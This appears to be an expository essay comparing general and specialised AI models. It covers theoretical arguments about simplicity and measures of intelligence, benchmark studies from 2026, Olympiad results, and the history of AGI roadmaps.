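Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure how simple a dataset is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A trillion zeros have a very short program, while a random string has none much shorter than itself. Nearly all possible datasets are like the random string, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets compress far more than that, so they belong to a tiny and unusually orderly fraction of possible datasets.

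Neural networks also seem to favour simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, then trained networks designed for photographs on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure, they still proved limits on the networks' errors that accounted for most of the networks' performance. GPT-3 strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and so did untrained networks of the same type with random weights.

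A single learner can also contain many specialised models and select one automatically, likely with only a small overestimate of its accuracy. By a standard bound that the paper quotes, if the learner picks the most accurate of 1,000 ready-made models on 10,000 held-out cases, that model's accuracy on those cases exceeds its true accuracy by at most about 2.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

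This is good evidence that a single learning method can serve many domains, but it leaves open whether a single trained network should cover them all. AlphaZero, for example, used one method to train a separate player for each game. The preference for simplicity also remains an assumption about the world. Wolpert makes this point about earlier attempts to get around the theorem with Kolmogorov complexity, and it applies here too, though Goldblum and colleagues do check the assumption against data.

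### Universal intelligence

If simple problems matter more than complicated ones, one can turn that preference into a score for general ability. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
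- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
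- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits counts for 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but gives 58 next. We think 10 is the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. Since the weights are unequal, No Free Lunch does not apply, and some agents can score higher than others.

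The measure penalises narrowness severely. Deep Blue earns nearly the full reward in chess, but chess has a tiny weight and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that it would score below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after each observation, because the crude program picks up simple patterns almost everywhere. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and chooses the best action. No computer can run it. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but suggest that a human might not score much above some learning algorithms, since much of the brain handles the particular signals from our senses.

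Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a practical test and acknowledged that this was not straightforward. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe environments. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little for any reasonable language, but a ten-bit difference in K changes a weight about a thousandfold, so the ranking of two similar agents could change with the language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

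The measure rewards breadth, but an agent's score does not depend on how it works inside. This independence is the measure's most important feature for the choice between the two routes, because a router with a thousand specialists counts as one agent and scores the same as a single network that behaves the same way.

### Chollet's rival measure

Legg and Hutter's score would be just as high if developers had written every skill into the agent by hand. Chollet's measure is meant to prevent this, by dividing what a system achieves by what it was given. For a chosen set of tasks, it is the average over tasks of

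ω · θ · Σ p · GD / (P + E)

Here ω is how much we value the task and θ is the level of skill that counts as success. The sum runs over the possible courses of training that bring the system to that level, and p is the probability of each. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the system cannot get from its starting knowledge plus the simplest program that fits its training examples. P, its priors, is the share of the solution that the system starts with. E, its experience, is the relevant new information it receives during training.

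Suppose, as an invented example, that ω and θ are both 1 and training always succeeds. A learner with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2 masters a game whose difficulty is 0.6, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. A second learner with the same priors needs experience of 0.5 to reach the same skill, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. Developers write 95% of the solution into a third program before it starts. At most 5% is left for it to work out, so it scores at most 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05, however well it plays.

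Chollet applies his measure of intelligence to the system that learns. When a training method produces a game-playing network, he counts the method as the intelligent system and calls the network a "skill program". On this view, AlphaZero's training method has some intelligence, but the chess-playing network it produces has none.

Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence. People are good at finding short routes on a flat map, but they do much worse at finding the longest route and can hardly handle shapes in four dimensions. Like the human body, the human mind can cope with far more than it evolved for, but only a small part of what is possible. Chollet therefore thinks an AI's intelligence should be measured on human tasks, starting from the knowledge people seem to be born with, for example that objects persist and other creatures have goals.

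This formula cannot be calculated either, because it also relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet offers it as a useful definition, not the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary, agrees that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the practical substitute, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. The formula would count a frontier model's relevant knowledge from pretraining as part of P, but the benchmark's count of actions leaves that knowledge out.

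### The average trap

Developers cannot use either measure to decide whether to build one model or many. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, try to prove that building many is better. They first argue that a single model trained on different tasks must be a compromise that suits none of them, which they call the average trap.

Suppose a model has one adjustable number, θ, which is the drug dose in milligrams that it recommends to every patient. Half the patients are children, who need 2 mg, and half are adults, who need 10 mg. The loss is (θ − 2)² for a child and (θ − 10)² for an adult. The average loss is lowest at θ = 6, where it is 16 and every patient's dose is wrong by 4 mg. Two specialised models, one set to 2 and the other to 10, would have no loss. If errors with children counted three times as much, the best compromise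 would be 4 mg. Liao and colleagues prove a version of this for models with many parameters. The penalty for each task grows with the square of the distance between the compromise and that task's ideal setting, and with how steeply the loss rises around that ideal.

The proof works because the model has no input showing whether the patient is a child or an adult. If the model also has a second parameter, b, and an input, z, which is 0 for a child and 1 for an adult, the dose can be a + b·z. Setting a = 2 and b = 8 then gives every patient the right dose, and the penalty disappears. A language model can almost always distinguish tasks in this way, because the request usually shows what kind of task it is.

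Liao and colleagues' own assumptions also allow a single network to match the specialists. They assume that each task's inputs lie on a distinct surface, so a router can tell from the input which specialist to use, and that large language models can approximate any function. A network that powerful could tell the tasks apart in the same way and behave differently on each. Their proof rules this out by assuming that each task has a single best setting of the parameters and that these settings differ. But large networks usually have many settings that do equally well on one task, and some of these may also do well on the others.

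A model can still fall into the trap if it is too small or if its training fails to find the shared solution. Gato did worse at Atari games than a network of the same size trained only on them. Liao and colleagues have this kind of loss in mind, but it comes from size and training, and their proof does not show that it must persist as models grow.

They do consider tasks that overlap. If half of what the tasks need is common to all of them, the penalty halves, and it reaches zero when the tasks overlap completely. In this account, overlap can only reduce the penalty, and practice on one task never improves another. Gato, however, learned to stack blocks in a new colour order far better than a network starting from scratch.

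### Testing the error ratio

Their other argument concerns data. Imagine a hospital record with 100 measurements, so that each patient is a point in a space of D = 100 dimensions. For any one disease, perhaps only d = 10 underlying factors vary, and the rest follow from them. A learner that has to cover the whole space needs 2¹⁰⁰ times as many examples, or about 10³⁰, to bring the nearest known case twice as close. One that only has to cover ten dimensions needs 1,024 times as many. Liao and colleagues therefore take the single model's error to fall in proportion to N^(−1/D), where N is the number of examples, and each specialist's error to fall in proportion to N^(−1/d). With K specialists, they put the ratio of the specialists' error to the single model's at

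K · N^(1/D − 1/d)

A ratio below 1 favours the specialists. With K = 10, D = 100 and d = 10, the exponent is −0.09. At a million examples the ratio is 10 × 10^(−0.54), or about 2.9, which favours the single model. The ratio falls to 1 only at about 130 billion examples. Liao and colleagues stress the case where N grows without limit, in which the formula favours the specialists.

However, this result is biased against the specialists. K appears in the formula because Liao and colleagues add up the errors of all ten specialists. In a routed system only one specialist answers each question, so the expected error is an average over tasks. They also leave out the increase in error from dividing the data, which leaves each specialist with only 100,000 examples. Correcting both gives a ratio of about 0.36, which clearly favours the specialists.

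| How the errors are compared (K = 10, D = 100, d = 10) | Ratio at one million examples | Examples needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of errors, every specialist gets all the data (the published ratio) | 2.9 | About 130 billion |
| Sum of errors, specialists divide the data | 3.6 | About 1.7 trillion |
| Average error, specialists divide the data | 0.36 | About 13 |
| The same, with the slower rates in the theorem the paper cites | 0.44 | About 14 |
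| The same, but the single model also exploits the ten dimensions | 1 | Equal at every size |

The fourth row is there because the paper cites a theorem with error rates of N^(−1/(2+D)) and then uses N^(−1/D), though this makes little difference. The last row matters much more. The cited theorem sets a limit for the hardest functions spread over a full 100-dimensional space, but Liao and colleagues assume that real data lie on thin, ten-dimensional surfaces. Even a learner that just copies the answer from the most similar known patient would benefit from this without being told about the surfaces, because the most similar patients lie on the same one. For each disease it would have the same 100,000 useful examples as the specialist, and would do about as well. It would do better if some of what it learned about one disease helped with another.

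The single model in the formula is also an implausibly poor learner. Ten times as much data would reduce its error by only 2.3%. In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to real language models, ten times as much text cuts the part of the loss caused by limited text by nearly half. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of error, but the gap is too large for the 100-dimensional learner to fairly represent a modern general model.

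The argument also depends on routing losses being close to zero. Liao and colleagues find that their bound on a neural router's error rate grows with the square root of the number of specialists. They argue that agents can collect almost unlimited feedback from the world to train the router. That may be true for a shop, but a hospital can't send kidney patients to the wrong specialist while the router learns. They also claim that there is an ideal number of specialists, because routing losses eventually outweigh the gains from specialisation. In their formula, both terms rise with K, the number of specialists, so the ideal number would be one unless dividing the work more finely also makes each task simpler.

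Real requests often need several specialists in turn, and the paper extends its argument to networks of agents. The chance that a network completes a job is the product of the chances of success at each step, so ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed only about 60% of the time. Liao and colleagues answer that good designs include agents that catch errors before they spread, and they blame current failures on bad design. Their theorem for networks assumes that a good design exists but doesn't show how to find one.

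They also count a mixture-of-experts network, such as the translation network with thousands of internal experts that Drexler cited, as an instance of the routed system they analyse. This concession weakens the case against single models, because if one network trained as a whole gets the benefits of routing, a general model can too.

### The case for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv made a broader case for specialisation. They argue that evolution made us good at seeing, moving and dealing with one another because our ancestors' survival depended on it. These skills feel easy to us but are hard for machines, and the reverse is true of chess. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, loses to a program that is not especially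 difficult to write. In their view, Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and chess is one of many things that humans do badly.

They next argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. They find the same pattern in nature, where a species suited to many habitats is rarely the best adapted to any of them, and in markets, where customers drop a product when a rival does the job better. In AI, they point to AlphaFold and doubt that a system that had to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at folding proteins.

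The argument is sound for infinitely many unrelated tasks, but no one plans to build a system for those. For the tasks people care about, the advantage of specialising depends on how much the tasks share. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each needing 10 units of training, and 8 of those units are the same for every task. A hundred specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while one general learner would need 8 + 100 × 2 = 208. If the tasks shared nothing, both would need 1,000. Goldfeder and colleagues recognise that training on related tasks can help, and that a broad system might match the specialist if it developed specialised parts internally. Their objection is therefore weaker against a general model with many internal experts than against one that uses all of its parameters for every task.

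Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied in December 2025 to LeCun's claim that general intelligence does not exist, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so in principle it can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought the same was true of large AI models. On chess, he found it more remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all. Elon Musk agreed with him.

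Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they do not think is obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right that the fraction is tiny, but it is just as tiny for every system anyone could build. With 60 yes-or-no inputs there are about 10¹⁸ possible cases, and so 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ possible ways to answer them. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10¹³ different settings. Specialists, general models and libraries of specialists can all cover almost none of these possibilities, so the fraction is no reason to prefer one to another. Hassabis's reply does not settle the matter either, because a system that could learn something with unlimited time and data may not learn it in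 practice.

The two sides' goals are closer than their language suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues reject most existing definitions of AGI and propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. But a system that can learn any human job without being rebuilt is general in the ordinary sense, even if it then specialises for each job. Like developers on the general-first route, they recommend starting with broad knowledge learned from unlabelled data, though they doubt that predicting the next word is the best way to acquire it. They would prefer models that predict how a situation will develop, and a variety of designs working together.

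Adaptation is probably a better target than a list of skills, which would never be finished. But "speed" needs a unit, and Goldfeder and colleagues do not choose one. AlphaZero played its 44 million practice games of chess within hours, so it learned very quickly in terms of time but needed far more games than any human beginner. Under Chollet's measure, all that experience would count against it. The choice of unit matters in medicine, where a system could have plenty of computing power but only a few hundred patients to learn from. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks are useful enough to count.

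LeCun has kept to this view of intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that in May 2026 he again dismissed language models as unintelligent, arguing that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. Within six months, general models had mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. A narrower criticism has held up better. Also in May 2026, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said that models still could not learn from experience.

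### What theory settles

A specialist network with the same design and size as a general one can in principle do at least as well on the specialist's task, because it could have the same weights. But whether training finds weights that good depends on how much data the specialist has to learn from.

A specialised chess program should easily gain an advantage over a general one because it can play itself without limit. A program for a rare kidney disease may have only 200 patients' records, and a network trained on those alone would learn very little. A general model has already been trained on how kidneys work and how similar diseases progress, so it could easily do better if that knowledge carries over. No theorem settles whether it will. The proofs on both sides assume how much tasks have in common, which only experiments on real tasks can measure.

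## Specialised and general models compared on the same tasks

In 2026 several research groups ran specialised and general models on the same questions. General models won some of these comparisons by a wide margin, and specialists won others narrowly. The models usually differed in size and age as well as in specialisation, so it is hard to tell from the scores how much difference specialisation made. Most of the specialists were general language models that developers had trained further on one field.

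### Laboratory science, astronomy and biology

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about chemistry, biology and materials science. Working scientists wrote the questions from published papers and their own experiments. A typical question comes with a gel image, a spectrum or a microscope picture, and the model has to work out which conclusion the evidence supports. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science models 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 54.9%. The science model Intern-S2 Preview-397B scored 29.0%, ahead of several general models.

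The mistakes may explain why scientific training helped so little. For a typical model, about a third of the errors came from misreading the image, such as taking the wrong value from a spectrum, and about a fifth came from relying on familiar science when the picture showed something else. Training on more chemistry papers would not fix the misreadings and might make models rely even more on familiar science.

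Han and colleagues say that the comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of differences in size, training or settings. The four science models in the test all come from one family, Intern, because few science models can read images. The general models' average would have been slightly higher if Anthropic's Claude models had not refused some questions about viruses, because each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

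Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, found a much larger gap. An AI judge scored each answer to 204 text questions from the American astronomy olympiad as 1, 0.5 or 0. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 0.708, even without extra reasoning effort, while AstroSage, a 70-billion-parameter model trained for astronomy, averaged 0.333. The judge came from the same family as GPT-5.5, but a second judge from Anthropic gave nearly the same scores, 0.694 and 0.363. The questions are public, so any of the models may have seen them in training.

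The age of the models probably matters more. AstroSage scored better than Llama 3.1 70B, a general model of the same size, which averaged 0.260. But OpenAI's newer GPT-OSS 20B, a general model with less than a third as many parameters, scored 0.328, about the same as AstroSage. Improvements in general training had made up for its smaller size and lack of specialised astronomy training.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) came closer to holding the training data constant. It tested a trillion-parameter model from Shanghai AI Laboratory that had learned general material together with more than 100 scientific tasks. The paper compared this model with Biology-Instructions, a specialised model trained on the same underlying data, on 21 biological tasks, such as predicting from a protein's sequence how brightly it will glow. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 and the specialised model 39.24.

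Two tasks account for nearly half of that difference. Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 against the specialist's 2.57 on protein brightness, and 72.70 against 19.79 on classifying enzymes. Without those tasks, its average lead would shrink from 13.2 points to 7.8. The specialist won four tasks, including sorting RNA molecules into families, where it scored 63.09 against 34.50. Intern-S1-Pro was much larger than the specialist, and its developers had rewritten the data into more fluent text. Its lead could come from its size, the rewriting or learning many subjects together, and the test does not show which.

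Han and colleagues counted this same model among their four science specialists, while its developers present it as a generalist that people can specialise. Both labels are reasonable, because the model is broader than Biology-Instructions but more focused on science than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 52.5 on the full set of biological sequence tasks, compared with 12.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini led by 69.0 to 63.3 on questions about microscope images. Specialised training helped most with material that general models rarely see, such as the long strings of letters that represent DNA and proteins.

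### Materials and neuroscience

Specialised models did better than general ones in two studies that trained the specialists on material very close to the test. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 multiple-choice problems from recent materials research. For each one, the model reads a description of a study and has to predict a result or draw a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general model they tested, scored 53.7%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, scored 36.7% before they trained it on materials science and 55.4% afterwards.

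Chen and colleagues trained the model in two main stages, first on about 10.9 billion tokens and then on 133,000 worked examples. Roughly four fifths of the tokens came from materials papers, and the rest were general text that kept the model from forgetting other skills. They also gave more weight to the groups of papers that best helped a stronger model solve practice problems, and added small modules for the atomic, intermediate and whole-object scales. In trials on a much smaller model, each refinement added no more than 2.5 points on FrontierMat, so ordinary further training on the papers probably produced most of the gain.

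The specialist's lead over GPT-6 Astra is too small to count as a win, because the 95% confidence interval for Astra's score runs from 48.9% to 58.4%. The specialist may also have had an unfair advantage. In one problem, the model is given the strengths of several braided carbon-fibre designs and must predict the strength of another. The pattern suggests a little under 290 megapascals, but the measured value was 328. The problem would be much easier for a model trained on the original paper.

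Chen and colleagues kept every FrontierMat problem, option and answer out of the training data, but some of the papers behind the problems could well have been among the two million the model was trained on. Those papers go back to 1998, and the only exclusions they list for their corpus are retracted papers, clinical medicine, papers from 2026 onwards and a random 1% of the rest. The model also improved by 14.0 points on questions from materials textbooks and by 8.6 on a set drawn from research papers, which suggests that overlap does not fully explain its gain on FrontierMat.

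Overlap is a bigger problem in neuroscience. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, built a network of about 20,000 facts, starting from one standard textbook. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on questions about single facts and pairs of facts, then tested it on questions that chain three to five of them. In one such chain, a brain region called the substantia nigra produces dopamine, which acts on the striatum, which regulates the motor cortex. The trained model answered 89.5% correctly, compared with 84.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 78.1% for the original Qwen model.

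The small specialised model did well at combining facts in longer chains than it had trained on. Its lead over Gemini grew from 3.8 points on three-fact chains to 5.8 on five-fact chains. But it had already studied the individual facts in the form the test used, and Gemini had not. Stephen and Jha acknowledge that Gemini would probably have improved with the same training, and that they tested only multiple-choice questions from one book's network of facts. It is reasonable to conclude that the small model had learned the textbook thoroughly, but not that it knew more neuroscience than Gemini.

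### Gains from specialising and the gap to the frontier

Comparing a specialist with a general model of the same size, ideally the one it was built from, gives a better measure of what specialisation adds. The table does this for three of the studies, with all scores as percentages.

| Field | General model of the same size | Specialist | Strongest general model tested | Gap before specialising | Gain from specialising |
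|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials (Chen and colleagues) | 36.7 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 18.7 |
| Neuroscience (Stephen and Jha) | 78.1 | 89.5 | 84.8 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| Astronomy (Lama and colleagues) | 26.0 | 33.3 | 70.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |

All three specialists improved on their general counterparts. To beat the best general model as well, a specialist had to gain more than the gap between its counterpart and that model. This gap was less than seven points for the neuroscience model and nearly 45 for AstroSage. A developer's choice of starting model can therefore matter more than the specialist training, especially since general models differ more in overall ability than in their strengths by subject. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) found this pattern in a mix of cheap and expensive models.

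Specialised training does not always improve performance. Lama and colleagues also tested AstroLLaMA, an astronomy model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 3.7 points below a general model of similar size. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a medical model from the Llama 3.1 8B family with its general counterpart on two tests of medical vocabulary. The medical model did worse on both and was overconfident about specialist terms. The extra training had made it rely too heavily on the parts of its network that respond to jargon, without reorganising what it knew.

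Specialist training also loses much of its value when a model has the relevant sources. *MedMeta* (2026) compared Google's general model Gemma with its medical version, MedGemma, on writing the conclusions of medical reviews that pool many studies. MedGemma did better when both worked from memory, but when both had the source material, neither human experts nor AI judges found a significant difference. Chen and colleagues gave their models no sources or tools, which may have favoured the specialist.

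In both FrontierMat and the neuroscience study, only one side received extra training. GPT-6 Astra would need to gain two points from materials training to move ahead of the specialist, about a tenth of what Qwen gained. Outsiders cannot test this because OpenAI does not release Astra's weights. The materials specialist was at a disadvantage in size, however. It uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so matching a frontier model is impressive, and it is much cheaper to run at scale. In the Intern-S1-Pro comparison, the general side had the advantage in size.

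### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

Mathematics allows a comparison over a longer period, because AI systems have attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad in three successive years. In this contest, school students write proofs for six new problems worth seven points each.

In 2024 Google DeepMind used two focused systems on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 worked on geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, which met the silver-medal standard, but neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. People first had to translate the problems into formal notation, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).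 The systems needed two to three days, while students have nine hours.

A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI AI models win milestone gold International Mathematical Olympiad* reports that both used general reasoning models that worked in ordinary language. Google's model, a version of Gemini, needed no translator and finished within the contest's time limit, and the Olympiad's markers graded it. Ammon News' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* reports that OpenAI did not officially enter and relied on other graders. Five students beat both models with full marks.

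In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both scored 42 out of 42 under official marking, as did only seven of the 666 students. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers by a deadline without human help, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The investor Deedy Das reported full marks for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the mathematics start-up Axiom Math. AI agents marked those four, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), so their scores are weaker evidence than the official ones. Xiaohongshu describes its entry as a large language model, but it is less clear how general Huawei's system is.

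The specialised systems led for one year before general models overtook them, including one from Google, which had also built the specialised systems. The main strength of the specialised systems was that a computer could check their proofs, but every problem first had to be put into formal notation. A general model could skip that step and use the same reasoning skills on all six problems. The two kinds of system overlapped, since Google had given its 2025 Gemini extra training on mathematical problems, and AlphaProof already contained a language model that had learned from general text.

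The three contests also used different problems, and Google did not publish a 2025 score for an updated AlphaProof, so the results do not show how much the specialised systems could have improved. General models have replaced those systems in mathematics but have also adopted their formal method. They now write computer-checked proofs too, as Anthropic's Claude did for the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 under a mathematician's guidance.

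### Protein structure and weather forecasting

Mathematics may have been unusually easy for general models to take over because it is written in words and symbols that are common in ordinary training text. The best-known specialised models for protein structure and weather work with other kinds of data.

Weather services have traditionally forecast by solving the equations of air flow, heat and moisture on a grid covering the globe, which takes a supercomputer. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, instead learned to forecast from 39 years of past weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. It repeats this step on its own predictions to produce a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one specialised chip. In DeepMind's tests, it was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of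 measures. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, cite GraphCast and AlphaFold 2 as evidence that designing a system for one domain pays off.

None of the research groups above tested a general model on protein folding or weather forecasting, so their results don't show whether one could match these specialised systems. The closest evidence, from the Intern-S1-Pro tests, favours specialised training. GPT-5.2 did even worse than Gemini 3 Pro on the biological sequence tasks, and both were far behind Intern-S1-Pro. Intern-S1-Pro also has a separate component for reading long series of measurements, such as heart recordings, and it beat every general model in the comparison on all nine tasks of that kind. The models it beat there were small or old, and the best general models have improved a lot since, so the size of the gap is probably out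 of date.

There is also less reason to replace these specialised models with general ones. A language model can call AlphaFold to get a protein structure, which takes far less computation than learning to predict structures itself. It would have to learn from the same measured proteins and weather records as the specialised models, and knowledge of law or literature would do little to make its numerical predictions more accurate. A general model could still take over the work around the prediction, such as choosing which proteins to study or explaining a storm warning to a town council.

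### When each kind of model wins

General models have the advantage when a task combines several skills. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) compared Jev, a specialised decision model, with six frontier models on 13 standard tests. Jev beat their median on three tests and was 1.2 points behind on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but it was 8.9 points behind on very hard science questions and 17.7 behind on mathematical word problems. The questions in Han and colleagues' test also require several skills, because a model has to read an image, recall the science and judge what the evidence supports.

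General models also benefit when users can supply the relevant documents, as the medical comparison shows, and when the field moves quickly. A hospital that spends a year training its own model on kidney disease may find that the next general model does better than its own when given the hospital's guidelines in the prompt.

A specialised model has better prospects when the data are plentiful, unusual in form and rare in general training text, and when there is a clear standard for a correct answer, such as a protein's measured shape. Cost and privacy can be enough reason to choose a specialised model even if it is no more accurate than a general one. Lama and colleagues note that an astronomy group can run an open specialised model on its own computers, control how the model behaves and keep the group's data there, which it can't do with GPT-5.5.

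Leitão Filho and colleagues add reliability to this list. They argue that for a fixed budget a model can be either broad or dependable. Their example is Mini-Enedina, a language model with just 37.5 million parameters that analyses how beams bend. It learned only from simulations that obey the laws of physics, and its outputs always had the correct structure. The argument for dependability is plausible for a task this narrow, but they present the trade-off as a conjecture, and correct structure does not guarantee correct numbers. Engineers already have the program that generated the training data and could use it directly for most purposes.

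AlphaFold and GraphCast are fully focused systems, because neither can do anything outside its domain. The materials model, by contrast, averaged 79.8% on six tests of general ability after its extra training, compared with 79.0% before, although it lost 2.3 points on MMLU. It still reads Chinese, solves school mathematics and answers everyday questions, so it is a general model with extra training in one domain and belongs to the general-first route.

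Specialised models of this kind get most of their ability from the models they are built on, so when a better open model appears, developers have to repeat the training or fall behind. Chen and colleagues could train Qwen's successor on the same 10.9 billion tokens of papers and worked examples, so the dataset is likely to stay useful for longer than the model they trained on it.

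## Roadmaps to general intelligence since 2009

A hospital deciding whether to train its own kidney model now or wait for the next general model would like to know what is coming, in what order and roughly when. In some industries, companies jointly draw up a technology roadmap to answer such questions. AI researchers have tried to draw one up for general intelligence since 2009, with much less success.

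### The chipmakers' roadmap

A new generation of computer chips needs hundreds of things to be ready at about the same time, including machines to print the circuits, purer chemicals and better test equipment. Different companies make them, and each may need ten years to develop its part. A company that finishes a printing machine years before anyone sells chemicals that work with it has wasted its money. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, began publishing a shared plan of what the industry would need and when. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined at the end of the decade.

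The starting point was the chips already in production, which were easy to measure. The goal was to keep up Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubled every few years. The 2001 edition began with features 130 nanometres wide and scheduled 90 nanometres for 2004, 65 for 2007 and further steps down to 22 in 2016. Each step shrinks lengths to about 0.7 times their previous size, so a transistor takes up about half the area and about twice as many fit on a chip. Specialists worked backwards from each size to detailed requirements, such as how precisely one layer of a chip must line up with the layer below. They coloured a requirement red if nobody knew how to meet it in a factory, which showed researchers where to put their effort.

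Chipmakers beat the roadmap's schedule and were selling chips they called 22-nanometre by 2012, although by then these names no longer matched any single measurement. The last edition of the roadmap came out in 2016, when further shrinking had become so difficult and expensive that it no longer gave the industry a common goal. Gruetzemacher and Paradice, in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, count the chipmakers among the successful users of roadmaps.

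An accepted roadmap has a known starting point, an agreed goal, steps whose order follows from the goal, and enough people who plan by it. Documents about AGI often have only some of these. A scale of levels measures how far a system has progressed but doesn't show how to get further. A company's plan may have dates and milestones, but it commits only that company. A list of possibilities names several ways forward without choosing among them.

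### The 2009 workshop

In October 2009 Ben Goertzel, who had helped to popularise the term AGI, and Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, held a small workshop in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap. Adams and eleven colleagues published the result in 2012. They thought the greatest obstacle to AGI was that researchers had no common framework for working together and comparing results.

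The participants could not name a starting point, because the existing approaches to AGI all assumed different ones, and they had no agreed target. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account by one of them, describes a more basic difficulty. Nobody knew how intelligence works, which parts of it are essential, or whether it rests on a few powerful principles or a huge collection of tricks.

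Adams and colleagues chose human-level ability across the full range of thinking as the target, with Nilsson's test of doing most paid jobs as a practical version of it. They based the starting point on child development, beginning at birth, and drew a chart with two axes. One axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages, in which infants learn to grasp and crawl, small children use words and pictures, schoolchildren handle basic logic, and adolescents reason about hypothetical events. The other uses ideas from Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children learn from other people and from tools such as books and calculators. A system would move from the newborn's corner of the chart to the educated adult's.

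This roadmap began with a child's birth, a stage that no existing program had gone through, whereas the chipmakers had begun with the chips they had. Programs in 2009 could already beat the world chess champion, yet they could not reliably pick up an unfamiliar cup.

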